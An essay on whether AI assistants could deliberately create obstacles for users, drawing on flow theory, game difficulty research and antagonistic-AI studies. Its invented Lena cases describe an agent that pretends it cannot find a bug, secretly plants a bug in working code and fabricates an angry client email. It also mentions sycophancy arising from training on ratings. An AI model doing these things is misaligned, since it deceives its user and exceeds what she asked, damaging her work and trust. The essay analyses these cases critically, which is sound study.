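# AI assistants that create challenge and adversity for their users' satisfaction

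## What an engineered challenge is

Developers of AI assistants mostly compete to make help faster and reduce the user's effort. Some researchers have asked whether an assistant could do its user more good by leaving some of that effort in place, or even adding to it. The assistant could withhold an answer, make a task harder, or stage a setback for the user to overcome. Video games have adjusted their difficulty to the player for decades, often without telling the player, and teachers and coaches make things hard on purpose. Unlike a game, an assistant works on the user's own affairs, so an obstacle it creates can cause the user real losses.

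*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind study, defines an assistant by its function, which is to plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. Under this definition, acting on the user's behalf means working within goals the user has set, so an assistant should not adopt goals of its own. Acting in line with expectations means avoiding surprise, so an assistant that finds a strategy the user would think improbable should reject it or check with the user first.

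An engineered challenge is an obstacle that an assistant deliberately creates, keeps in place or makes harder because of the effect it expects on the user. An obstacle counts as deliberate if it is there for its effect, whether a designer wrote the rule, the user ordered it, or training favoured the behaviour because of how users responded. The assistant need not have intentions as a person does. Adversity is a narrower term for a challenge that also brings real loss, distress or risk, beyond the effort of meeting it. A hard puzzle is a challenge, but it becomes adversity if someone loses a night's sleep over it before an exam, even if whoever set the puzzle never finds out.

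Researchers in human-computer interaction use a related term, "productive friction". *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes it as deliberate constraints on an interaction that add effort or interruption to support engagement, reflection, critical reasoning or the user's agency. The paper's design unlocks AI help only after the user has engaged with the problem. Such friction slows access to help, whereas an engineered challenge can also be a new problem that the assistant creates.

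### What the obstacle is for

An obstacle created for its effect on the user may serve satisfaction, engagement or wellbeing. Satisfaction is how pleased a person is, or reports being, at a stated time. The time matters because someone stuck on a bug in the afternoon may curse the assistant that would not help, then be proud of the fix by evening. Engagement is how much and how long people use a product, which a company can measure from their behaviour without asking them. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, and it can go badly for someone who is pleased with a product and uses it for hours a day. Flow, the absorbed and effortful concentration that feels rewarding in itself, might raise all three or only satisfaction and engagement.

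Users' satisfaction can fall without a matching change in how much they use an assistant or how good their work is. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of the same chatbot, ranging from one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement to one told to agree and validate. In the first study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Those who had the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 on average, against 4.41 for the chatbot without special instructions, but they talked to it about as much (3.57 exchanges per discussion against 3.38). In the second study, 198 other people used the four versions for feedback on their own emails, and their final drafts showed no detectable difference in quality. A developer who tracked only one of these measures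 would have learned little about the others, though the tasks were short and the grade of an email is a poor measure of wellbeing.

A system comes to pursue a target because its developer adjusts it using numerical feedback, such as ratings or usage data. In training on ratings, people score or compare the assistant's answers, and the developer fits a second model to predict their scores and repeatedly adjusts the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. In tuning on usage data, the developer gives two versions to different groups of users and keeps the one whose users stay longer or come back more often. Neither procedure requires anyone to decide whether users should struggle. Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, point out that ratings typically record how a person feels about a response in the moment, so training may favour the least discomforting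 answer over the one that does most good later. Cheng (2025) finds that the same incentive drives sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree too much, because users prefer it and training comes to favour it. Training on ratings alone would probably lead assistants to remove obstacles, but tuning on usage data could add them if well-placed obstacles brought people back. Game developers already place obstacles using dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA), which automatically changes a game's difficulty in response to how the player is doing.

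### Disagreement, refusal and plain failure

Assistants frustrate people in many ways that aren't engineered. Most of these can be recognized because the assistant would do the same thing even if the struggle had no effect on the user.

Honest disagreement is not an engineered challenge, because the assistant would disagree even if doing so did not benefit the user. It mentions a hole in the user's plan because the hole is there. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot was instructed to point out faults in the user's reasoning, hold its position unless the user brought new evidence or a good reason, and stay respectful. It received lower ratings because it disagreed, or perhaps because of its tone (the experiment could not separate the two), but nobody had designed it to displease. Refusals on safety grounds are not engineered challenges either. An assistant that will not explain how to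 make a nerve agent is protecting other people, and it would refuse just as firmly if the refusal taught the user nothing. The same is true of failure through lack of ability, since an assistant that cannot find a bug would give the user the fix if it had one.

A challenge can be partly engineered. If an assistant delivers a true criticism harshly because harshness makes people try harder, only the harshness is engineered. A feigned failure is more troublesome because it looks exactly like a real one to the user. Whether the assistant would have acted the same way without the effect on the user depends on causes inside the system, which a conversation does not reveal. A developer who can read the system's instructions and logs has a better chance of finding out.

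### Lena's six cases

Lena, an invented user, is building a guesthouse booking website with an agent that can change her code and access her email.

- **Case A.** Lena wants to become a better programmer. She asks the agent for harder exercises and gets them.
- **Case B.** Her site lets two guests book the same room for the same night, and she asks for a fix. The agent gives her a hint and tells her that it is holding the answer back.
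- **Case C.** She has the same bug and makes the same request. The agent pretends that it cannot find the fault.
- **Case D.** The code works. The agent plants a bug in it for her to find and does not tell her.
- **Case E.** The agent leaves the code alone and sends her an angry email from a client it has invented, complaining of a ruined weekend.
- **Case F.** The agent does what it did in D, but some weeks earlier Lena agreed that it might surprise her with problems now and then.

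| Case | Who makes the obstacle? | Does Lena know? | What can she lose? | Did she agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent, on her order | Yes | Time and effort | Yes, she asked for it |
| B | Lena, by mistake; the agent leaves it in place | Yes | Time, perhaps a deadline | No, but she can object at once |
| C | Lena, by mistake; the agent leaves it in place | No | Time, and a true picture of what the agent can do | No |
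| D | The agent | No | Time, working code, perhaps real bookings | No |
| E | The agent, which also makes up a person | No | Peace of mind, and whatever she does in reply | No |
| F | The agent | She knows that surprises may come, not that this is one | The same as in D | Yes, in advance and in general terms |

In B, Lena can argue with the agent or take her question to another one. In C, she doesn't know there is anything to argue about, and she may conclude that the bug is harder than it is, or that she is worse at her job than she is. The agent withholds a benefit in both cases, but in D it takes something away, since her site worked before the agent touched it. In E, the trouble is in her dealings with other people rather than in the code, and she may write an apology, offer a refund or lie awake. In F, the planted bug, the silence about it and the possible damage are the same as in D,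 and the only difference is what she agreed to beforehand. Standing consent is this sort of permission, which a person gives in advance for a kind of treatment whose instances nobody will announce.

All six are engineered challenges. A is unlikely to be adversity, and E almost certainly is, because the email works by upsetting her. Whether the other four are adversity depends on facts the agent may not have, such as whether the site goes live tonight.

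By Gabriel and colleagues' definition, the agent in C, D and E acts outside an assistant's function, because each of those obstacles works only if Lena does not expect it. F is harder to classify because she expects surprises, though not this one. Gabriel and colleagues deliberately kept moral criteria out of their definition, so this classification does not settle whether the agent wrongs her. Whether it manipulates her depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute.

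### Agents that can reach a user's accounts

A chatbot confined to its own window can manage A, B and C. A program needs permission to change Lena's files for D, and a way to show her a message that seems to come from somebody else for E. Consumer products now come with much of that access. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. In December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, who had previously needed a $100 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, within the accounts the user has connected. Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct compete with Dots.

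TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) adds that each Dot has its own cloud computer. Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Muse and Dots can both access a user's emails, logins and calendar events. Lena's combination of email and code is even older. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*, OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent could connect to Gmail and to GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code.

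Such access would also help an agent fit an obstacle to its user. It could learn from Lena's inbox how her clients write and which complaint she would believe, and from her calendar which evening she has free. Months of her code would be good evidence of which bugs she can find alone and which she can't. An agent that is always on could also watch her work and remove the bug if she is still stuck at midnight. All this is inference from the agents' permissions. The reporting on Dots, Muse and the ChatGPT agent shows what they can do, but it contains no evidence that any of them stages obstacles for its users.

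### Antagonistic AI

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman's 2024 paper is the closest design proposal to engineered challenge. They define antagonistic AI as systems that oppose the user by being hostile, dismissive or disagreeable, by interrupting, or simply by being difficult. They also use the term for the method of designing such systems, which is to invert a behaviour that users expect of current AI. The antagonism can be adversarial, when the system is the user's opponent in a game that only one side can win; argumentative, when it opposes the user's beliefs or ideas; or personal, when it attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character.

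Cai and colleagues first experimented on themselves. They prompted existing language models to play parts such as "Debbie Downer", which harshly criticises any idea the user offers, and one of them kept using it for brainstorming at work. Another described a personal difficulty, got a flippant dismissal, and put the phone down to get on with other things. Some of the trials went wrong. In one, a researcher got the reply that quitting smoking was a stupid idea.

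They then held a two-hour workshop with 17 people from university mailing lists and their own networks. The participants spent about five minutes calling out words for how AI systems usually behave ("apologetic", "subservience"), five minutes inverting those words, and five more discussing where the inverted traits might help someone. Five teams then had 45 minutes to each design a fictional product, which they pitched to the room for criticism. One product, Holmes.ai, would interrupt its user when they were about to make a poor decision, such as overspending on food delivery. The Coming-Out Assistant would play out hostile reactions so that young LGBTQ+ people could rehearse for them. Tough Love would give brutally honest feedback at work.

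Cai and colleagues drew up seven possible benefits from the trials, the workshop and their reading. Antagonistic systems might build resilience, provide catharsis, entertain, promote personal or collective growth, prompt self-reflection, strengthen and diversify people's ideas, and bond people through shared discomfort. They attach conditions to all of this, grouped under consent, context and framing. The seven benefits are hypotheses, since the workshop didn't measure any effects, and Cai and colleagues write that its speculative nature rules out firm conclusions about impact. Eleven of the 17 participants had some background in computer science and most were excited about new technology, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that other people would be enthusiastic.

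The proposal only partly overlaps with engineered challenge. Cai and colleagues mainly explored antagonism in what a system says, and much less in how the whole interaction is set up. Lena's agent can be kind in Case B while it withholds the answer, and a chatbot that insults people for their amusement puts no obstacle in their way. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Why does AI have to be nice?*, Arawjo complained that people confuse calls for harmless AI with calls for polite AI. Case D illustrates the difference, since the agent could be courteous throughout while it breaks Lena's code.

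The user studies closest to the proposal have tested AI systems that contradict people or slow them down, but not ones that stage setbacks in their lives. Contradiction tends to reduce goodwill. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), trust averaged 4.56 for a chatbot that opposed people's views, 5.17 for one that reinforced them and 5.49 for one that gave a balanced picture, although some people praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a contrarian AI teammate lowered satisfaction with the teamwork compared with both a supportive AI teammate and an all-human team. It also lowered psychological safety, people's sense that they can speak up without being punished for it. Slowing people down had more mixed results. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions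 for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 participants wrote with a chatbot under six kinds of friction and felt that the writing was more their own, but it took more work and time.

The most encouraging result comes from *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), which draws on adversarial design, an older tradition that treats conflict as productive. Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to improve a city's website for reporting problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, one group reviewed its own work, a second worked through written prompts about conflicts between the people affected, and a third faced an agent that raised objections on behalf of residents and city staff in a deliberately adversarial tone. The third group knew that an AI had generated the objections. These students edited 1.93 of their ideas on average,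 against 0.53 in the self-review group, and reported more change in their thinking (5.33 against 3.60 out of 7). They rated the agent fairly enjoyable (5.13 out of 7), though one felt that it had dismissed the whole design as worthless. But the students with the agent and those with the written prompts gave the same average rating for how far they had reconsidered what makes a design effective (5.47, against 4.00 for self-review), so the adversarial agent had no advantage over written prompts on that measure.

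## Does a challenge matched to skill make people happier?

Flow theory, which the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi set out in 1975, is the best-known reason to expect that an obstacle could please someone. *Applications of flow to work* lists six components of flow that he identified from the start. The person concentrates; action and awareness merge, as when a pianist stops thinking about her fingers; self-consciousness fades; the person feels in control; they can tell at once how things are going; and the activity is worth doing for its own sake ("autotelic"). Later research added clear immediate goals, a distorted sense of time, and a balance between challenge and skill. Psychologists still disagree about which of these belong in the definition, and some define flow as absorption alone.

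Designers are most interested in the balance between challenge and skill because they can adjust it. According to flow theory, people get bored when a task is too easy for them, get anxious when it is too hard, and enjoy themselves most somewhere in between, so a graph of enjoyment against difficulty is an inverted U. In later versions, skill and challenge must also both be high, so a trivial task does not produce flow in a beginner who can barely do it.

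If the theory is right, an assistant can satisfy its user simply by matching challenges to the user's skill. Lena's agent would estimate how good she is at finding bugs, then leave her the ones she can only just find.

### What the theory predicts

The theory predicts that enjoyment rises with a person's chance of failing at a task, up to a peak, and then falls. To test this properly, a researcher needs to know in advance where the peak is, because otherwise almost any result fits. If people prefer the easiest of three tasks, for example, a defender of the theory can say that all three were past the peak.

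Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura came closest to giving a number when they wrote that people enjoy experiences they believe to be near a "50/50 balance". Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, point out that nobody has specified what the 50/50 refers to. It could be how often the person succeeds, or how likely they think they are to succeed. Self-determination theory, a rival account of motivation based on the needs for autonomy, competence and connection to others, also recommends "optimal challenge". But its founders define this as demands that a person can master most of the time (quoted in Deterding's 2025 talk to other researchers, *Chasing Engaging Ingredients in Design*), which sounds much easier than 50/50.

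The prediction also depends on whether we mean objective or felt difficulty. Objective difficulty is the chance of failing, which an observer can estimate from results. Felt difficulty is how hard the task seems to the person doing it, which an observer can learn only by asking. The two can differ. In *Atari Games Challenge* (Jarma Montoya, Manca and colleagues, 2026), 19 students played two-minute rounds of three old video games, each at three difficulty settings. In a boxing game, harder settings lowered the players' sense of mastery, apparently by lowering their scores, since the effect faded once the researchers took the score into account. In a shooting game, harder settings felt more challenging whatever the score, and players explained afterwards that they had judged difficulty by the number of enemies. In a spelling game, the setting had no detectable effect on how players felt, probably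 because they hadn't yet understood the rules. A study of 19 people can't establish much, but these results suggest that failure rates can be a poor measure of felt difficulty.

Most of the evidence for flow theory concerns how difficult people felt a task was. In *The challenge–skill balance and antecedents of flow*, Fong, Zaleski and Leach (2015) combined 28 studies of how the balance between challenge and skill relates to flow and to intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Cutting and colleagues report that all 28 relied on people's own ratings of difficulty, skill or balance. There is reason to think that such ratings inflate the relationship. Hardly anyone would say that a task was "too hard" and also that they would have enjoyed it less had it been balanced. Some studies even took their measure of balance from one part of a flow questionnaire and correlated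 it with the rest. Even so, the relationship between balance and intrinsic motivation was small (z = 0.24, equivalent to a correlation of about the same size, which would account for less than 6% of the variation between people).

Cutting and colleagues knew of only five earlier studies that had compared the objective difficulty each person faced with a separate measure of enjoyment or engagement, and the results conflict. In online chess, researchers including Csikszentmihalyi measured balance by the value of the pieces each side had left, and found that enjoyment followed an inverted U. A follow-up with digital games found the same shape. In a large study of an online maths game, however, people played longer the easier it was. In a children's reading game, pupils held to 60% success were as engaged as those held to 80%. The fifth study returned to the maths game and found an inverted U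 only among players who had chosen their own difficulty setting. Players whose setting the researchers had assigned at random, without telling them, again preferred it easy. People who pick a hard setting may differ from people who pick an easy one, so the choice itself may not have produced the curve. Still, the result raises doubts about having an assistant set the difficulty for its user.

### Zombies and owls

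Klarkowski, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Operationalising and Evaluating Sub-Optimal and Optimal Play Experiences through Challenge-Skill Manipulation*, report one of the more favourable experiments. They had 45 people play three versions of Left 4 Dead 2, a zombie shooter, for ten minutes each. The medium version kept the game's usual zombies and its built-in dynamic difficulty adjustment. The easy version had no zombies, which left players to collect gas canisters from an empty port. In the hard version, an ordinary zombie had 1,000 points of health instead of 50, and its hits from the front did 20 points of damage instead of 2.

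Players rated their interest and enjoyment at 5.5 out of 7 for the medium version, 4.99 for the hard one and 3.49 for the easy one. All three differences were statistically significant, and flow theory predicts this order. But the design favoured that result. The easy version had no zombies, which removed the fighting as well as the difficulty, so it may have been dull because there was nothing to shoot. Everyone played the hard version last, to keep frustration from carrying over to the other two, and by then players were more practised and more tired. Klarkowski and colleagues also assumed, without checking, that the medium version matched each player's skill. Their volunteers were keen gamers, who rated their own experience at 6.1 out of 7.

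Two other results also fit the theory less well. Players who were overwhelmed had an experience much closer to the best one than players who were unchallenged, so the curve is lopsided even in this study. Players also felt as competent in the easy version (5.13 out of 7) as in the medium one (4.90), though they enjoyed the easy one far less. A few dealt with the boredom by inventing their own challenges, such as racing the clock or juggling the canisters.

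To control the balance for each player separately, Cutting and colleagues wrote a board game, *Explorers vs Owls*, in which a person and an AI opponent move figures across tiles worth one to three coins. Each tile turns to lava when a figure leaves it, and whoever collects the most coins wins. Before each move, the AI simulated thousands of ways the game might continue. It then looked for the move most likely to end the game at a margin the researchers had chosen, whereas a normal game-playing program would look for the move most likely to win. The target was a 15-point loss for the AI in the easy condition, a draw in the balanced condition, and a 15-point win for the AI in the hard condition. A typical player scored about 30 points.

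The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data and recruited 311 people online. After a tutorial, each person played two full games in one condition and filled in a questionnaire about enjoyment. The researchers then told participants they had done enough to be paid and offered them another game.

| | Easy | Balanced | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin the AI aimed for (player's score minus AI's) | +15 | 0 | −15 |
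| Median margin reached | +18 | −1 | −15 |
| Players who won | 100% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| Mean enjoyment (possible range 7 to 49) | 39.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

Neither enjoyment (p = 0.277) nor the choice to play again (p = 0.183) differed significantly between conditions, and the balanced group did not rank first on either measure. Players in all three conditions felt about equally in control of the game, which suggests they had not noticed the manipulation.

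With about a hundred people in each group, a large peak at the balanced condition would almost certainly have shown up, but a small one might not have. The gap between 20% and 30% in the last row could be real or could be chance. Players in the balanced group had an average margin near zero, but 63% of them lost, mostly by a little, and only 13% won. If "50/50" refers to the odds of winning, no group in the experiment had them. Cutting and colleagues concede that the best margin, if there is one, may lie somewhere they did not test. They also suspect that the game may have been fun at any difficulty, because it was new and charming and was played for only about seven minutes by people who usually get duller tasks.

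In *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour*, Deterding and Cutting (2023) partly addressed these worries with a second preregistered study. 309 people played five matches of a similar game against an AI that played to win, to draw or to lose. This time the researchers also asked which condition felt balanced, and players chose the one where the AI played to draw. Yet balance made no difference to how people behaved, and the predicted inverted U did not appear consistently across the measures of positive experience. Defenders of flow theory cannot explain these results by saying that a different condition felt balanced to the players. Deterding and Cutting add that both flow theory and self-determination theory are too vague for any experiment to test them severely.

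In the 2025 talk, Deterding said more bluntly that players perceive a draw as most balanced, enjoy easy games and seek hard ones. If that is right, a designer who wants satisfaction should make games easier than an even match, and one who wants engagement should make them harder. I would not rely on it heavily, though, since it is a one-line summary on a slide.

### Learning as the source of enjoyment

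Cutting and colleagues themselves raised a good objection to these null results. If people enjoy getting better at things, the study's design removed what they enjoy, because the AI adapted to each player. Someone who improved met a better opponent and saw the same final margin as before. The median change between the first and second full games was one point or less.

Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) argue in *Leveling up fun* that enjoyment follows learning progress, the rate at which a person's understanding of a task improves. People usually learn fastest at medium difficulty, because they have nothing left to learn from a task that is too easy and can't yet learn from one that is too hard. On this view, people would enjoy medium difficulty only while they are learning from it.

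Brändle and colleagues drew part of their evidence from three games whose players build levels for one another to play and rate: Robozzle, a puzzle game (7,994 levels and 376,341 votes), Trackmania, a racing game (138,662 levels and 614,770 votes), and Super Mario Maker, a game of running and jumping (115,032 levels and 795,313 votes). For each game, they fitted a curve relating ratings to difficulty. The curve's squared term was negative in all three (−0.04, −0.47 and −0.002, each with p < 0.001), which means that the curve bends downwards. The sizes of these terms can't be compared, because each game measures difficulty and enjoyment differently. With this many votes, even a slight bend is statistically significant.

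The measures also vary in quality. Robozzle's difficulty scores are players' own ratings, so they have the same circularity problem as the flow questionnaires. Trackmania's enjoyment score is a raw count of awards, so a level could score well just because many people played it. Super Mario Maker has the best data, since it measures difficulty as the share of players who tried a level and failed to finish it. But the inverted U fits that game worst. Players liked medium levels, but they also liked very easy levels better than slightly harder ones. Brändle and colleagues suggest that people enjoy succeeding as well as learning. They also found that players preferred levels about as hard as the creator's label had led them to expect.

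None of these data sets records what anyone learned. To measure learning more directly, Brändle and colleagues ran two experiments and compared people with a simulated learner. In the first, 98 people guessed the next number from each of a series of machines. Each machine's numbers scattered around a fixed average, closely for some machines (a variance of 0.1) and widely for others (up to 1,000). After three guesses on a machine, people could move to the next one whenever they liked. Everyone received a flat $3 for the ten minutes.

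The simulated learner keeps a running estimate of the machine's average. After each new number, it moves the estimate by a fraction *K* of its error, where *K* = *P* / (*P* + *V*). *V* is the machine's variance, and *P* is the learner's remaining uncertainty, which starts at 10 and shrinks with every number. When *V* is 1,000, *K* starts at about 0.01, so the estimate barely changes. When *V* is 0.1, *K* starts at about 0.99, so the learner learns nearly everything from the first number. When *V* is 10, *K* falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, so learning continues for several guesses. The learner leaves once its updates become too small, so it stays longest with machines of medium variance.

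People did something similar, but they stayed longest at a variance of 1, where the simulated learner on these settings had little left to learn after the first guess. Brändle and colleagues can explain this, because the simulated peak moves to a lower variance if the learner expects less scatter at first. The explanation is reasonable, but nobody measured people's expectations beforehand. A theory is hard to test if its peak can be moved to fit the data, and "50/50" was too loose in a similar way, though more so.

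In the second experiment, 44 people uncovered tiles on grids, and the tile values were easier to predict on some grids than on others. People opened the most tiles on fairly predictable grids and fewer on the most predictable ones, though the evidence for that drop comes from a single level of predictability. They also opened more tiles where the point values were higher, although the points earned them no reward. The effect was modest, at roughly 8% more tiles for each step on the researchers' scale.

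Brändle and colleagues cite the *Explorers vs Owls* experiment as support, arguing that the preference for medium difficulty disappeared when the AI suppressed learning. But Cutting and colleagues had no comparison group in which the AI left players' progress alone, so nobody knows whether those players would otherwise have preferred medium difficulty. They also found no link between improvement and enjoyment (r = 0.039), although players had only two games in which to improve.

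Researchers may also have overlooked learning because of the questionnaires they use. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) examined how self-determination theory defines competence, the need that optimal challenge is supposed to satisfy, and found three meanings: seeing that one's actions have effects, performing a task well, and growing more capable. The common questionnaires measure almost only performing well. This would explain why Klarkowski's players felt so competent in an empty port, where they performed perfectly and learned nothing. The distinction also matters to the theory, because people who only want to perform well should choose tasks they are certain to succeed at, so a preference for challenge makes more sense in people who want to grow.

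Researchers could separate the effects of balance and progress by varying them independently. Cutting and colleagues propose using their AI to induce different rates of improvement. One group could play five games that all end in a draw. A second could lose by ten points, then by five, then draw, then win by five and by ten. A third could get the second group's results in reverse. The average margin would be zero in all three groups. The first group should be happiest if people enjoy balance, and the second if they enjoy progress. Because the second group also finishes on a win, a fourth should draw four times and then win by ten, to test the effect of the final win. Scripted scores would show only whether people enjoy the appearance of progress. To study real progress, the researchers would also need a group that plays an opponent of fixed strength, and they would have to test everyone's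 skill before and after.

### Games that people expect to lose

Some very popular games seem to refute the balance theory. Soulslike games, named after the Dark Souls series, kill the player again and again, and people buy them for that difficulty. *Struggle as Flow* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 player reviews of three soulslikes, Elden Ring, Sekiro and Dark Souls III. Reviewers tended to describe their early fights in terms of violence and their later ones in terms of dance and music. Many blamed their deaths on their own greed or panic, and a surprising number called the games relaxing, because the fights took all their attention and left none for other worries. The paper calls this "resilient flow", absorption that continues through failure because the player sees the failure as fair and instructive.

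The sample can't show how common this is. Sun and colleagues kept only reviews by people with more than 50 hours of play, and only those that other users had voted most helpful. As the researchers acknowledge, this leaves out people who gave up early. The reviews are better evidence of what it feels like to persist.

Whether hard games such as Elden Ring refute flow theory depends on what counts as failing. A player who dies forty times before beating a boss has failed 98% of the attempts but has still beaten the boss. Flow theory does not specify whether the failure rate that should be near one half is measured per attempt or per boss. Learning progress explains the case more easily, because a player whose character dies loses resources but keeps everything they learned about the enemy's habits. The finding about expectations also explains it more easily, because people who buy Elden Ring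 generally expect it to be hard.

Fairness also matters when an assistant creates the challenge. Soulslike players blame themselves when they lose, usually rightly, because the rules are consistent and enemies signal their attacks. Lena in Case D might wrongly blame herself for the bug.

For *On the dynamics of affective states during play* (2025), Volden, Jarma Montoya and colleagues built a deliberately confusing puzzle game and interrupted 40 players every minute to ask which one or two of five states described them: engaged, confused, frustrated, bored or neutral. Of 747 reports, 400 mentioned confusion and only 30 mentioned boredom. Players reported confusion together with engagement 97 times, but frustration together with engagement only 28 times. Volden and colleagues take this to fit a model from research on learning, in which engaged people become confused when they hit an obstacle,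 then become engaged again if they work it out or frustrated if they get stuck. Players who reported more confusion also tended to feel less mastery at the end. The study had no clearer version of the game for comparison, so it does not show that confusing people makes them happier. It does suggest that people can be confused for a while and still be engaged, and that designers should worry more about people who stay confused.

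### Setting the difficulty for Lena

Suppose Lena's agent chooses bugs that she has an even chance of finding alone. These experiments give little reason to expect that this will satisfy her more than easier bugs would. Matching difficulty to skill doesn't reliably make people more satisfied, and doing it perfectly could backfire if learning is what they enjoy. If the agent makes the work harder exactly as fast as Lena improves, she will solve half her exercises in June and half in September, and she will have no sign that she has become a better programmer. The agent could let her see her progress by having her retry an exercise she couldn't solve in June.

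The findings from the maths game and the Super Mario levels also suggest that it is better to let her pick the difficulty and tell her honestly how hard each exercise is, as in Case A, than to adjust the difficulty without telling her. This inference is tentative because both findings come from games rather than people's own work.

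## How games read their players and adjust difficulty

In dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA), the software repeatedly measures a signal from the player, estimates the player's state from it, compares the estimate with a target, and adjusts the game to bring the two closer. No instrument measures boredom directly, so the estimate is partly a guess. Someone also has to decide what the target state should be.

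### Hamlet

Hunicke and Chapman, in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, describe Hamlet, a system they built into the engine of the shooting game Half-Life. They wanted to detect when a player is "flailing", or repeatedly getting into fights without enough health or ammunition. To predict this, they used inventory theory, the mathematics that businesses use to avoid running out of stock. They treated the player's health as the stock and enemy attacks as the demand on it.

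Hamlet records how much damage the player takes over time. Suppose the damage per second has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and each second is independent of the others. The total over *t* seconds is then roughly normally distributed, with mean *tμ* and standard deviation *σ*√*t*. A player with *z* points of health runs out with probability

1 − Φ((*z* − *tμ*) / (*σ*√*t*)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. To take invented numbers, a player with 45 points of health might lose 3 a second on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Over ten seconds she can expect to lose 30 points, with a standard deviation of about 19, so she has a 21% chance of dying. A health pack worth 15 points would cut that to about 6%.

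The independence assumption is unrealistic because enemies who have cornered a player will hit her repeatedly. Hunicke and Chapman call the result a crude indicator of need and trust it most for the near future.

The plan gave Hamlet two ways to adjust difficulty. It could weaken enemies already attacking, which has a predictable effect but may look odd if an accurate enemy suddenly starts missing. It could also change things the player has not yet seen, for example by leaving more supplies on dead enemies. Players are less likely to notice these changes, but their effects are harder to predict, and in the worst case each correction would require another. Before acting, Hamlet would also check how often the player had died, how often she had repeated this fight and how often it had already helped her, because constant rescue would make the game dull.

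The target health depends on the policy. "Comfort Zone" keeps the player at about 50% health, with occasional swings towards 25% or 75%. "Discomfort Zone", for experienced players, keeps her at 15 or 20% most of the time. Both policies can use the same measurements and formula, so the designer has to choose the target and can't derive it from the player's data.

Hunicke and Chapman were still experimenting with the adjustment rules and had not yet run their tests on players. They planned to monitor players' heart rates and to consider Hamlet a success if it kept players equally aroused while keeping them alive longer. That result would not have shown that players enjoyed the game more.

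### The director in Left 4 Dead

Left 4 Dead, the zombie shooter from Klarkowski's experiment, has a system called the AI Director that paces the attacks on a team of four. Booth's *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead* explains how Valve, the game's developer, made it work. The director gives each player a number that Booth calls "emotional intensity". The number rises when zombies injure the player, put her out of action or drag her off a ledge. It also rises when a zombie dies near her, and rises more the closer the zombie is. When no zombies are attacking her, it falls gradually towards zero. The director acts on the highest of the four numbers, so the attacks can ease for the whole team when one player is in trouble.

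The attacks follow a cycle. The director sends all the ordinary threats, including mobs of 20 to 30 zombies, until the number crosses a threshold. It continues for another 3 to 5 seconds, then cuts the threats to a minimum and waits for the fight to end. A lull of 30 to 45 seconds follows, or less if the team moves far enough ahead, and the cycle starts again. The most powerful enemies arrive regardless, because leaving them out changed the pacing too much.

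Unlike Hamlet, which is designed to keep the player within a range, the director is designed to alternate between extremes. Booth took the pattern from Counter-Strike, an online shooter in which quiet tension gives way to sudden combat. He reasoned that constant combat tires people and long inactivity bores them. The director's pacing requires only a running tally of what has just happened to each player, not an estimate of skill.

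Everything on Booth's list is an event in the game, so the director's score may not match what a player feels. A veteran calmly shooting zombies at close range would score high, and a terrified beginner hiding in a quiet corridor would score close to zero. Other descriptions suggest that the director detects more than this. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026) describes it as responding to signals of stress, and GamesRadar's *The Making Of... Left 4 Dead* describes it as monitoring how agitated players seem.

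Booth (2009), in *Replayable Cooperative Game Design*, concedes that the estimate is crude but says the pacing works. He cites the game's sales of more than 2.5 million retail copies in six months and its more than 40 awards, but these don't show how much the director contributed to the game's success. Still, a crude estimate is plausibly good enough when an error results in only one extra mob of zombies.

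### What a model of the player can observe

Hamlet and the director mostly track the last few minutes of play. A player model is a running estimate of a person's skill, mood, preferences or likely next action, and it can draw on a much longer history.

The simplest way to model a player is with a skill rating. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between the two players' ratings. A player rated *A* facing an opponent rated *B* has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. After the game, the player's rating changes by a constant times the actual score minus the expected score. An assistant could treat an exercise as the opponent. If Lena has a rating of 1400 and the exercise 1600, her expected score is 0.24. With a constant of 20, solving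 it would raise her rating by about 15 points and failing would lower it by about 5.

A rating reflects only results. Lena loses the same 5 points whether the exercise was beyond her or her phone rang halfway through. The rating also reduces her abilities to one number, although she may be good with databases and bad with page layouts, and it doesn't measure whether she enjoyed herself. Some systems respond to the state of play instead of using a rating. *Minibal* (2026) describes a game-playing program, AlphaDDA1, that changes how deeply it searches for a move based on its estimate of who is ahead.

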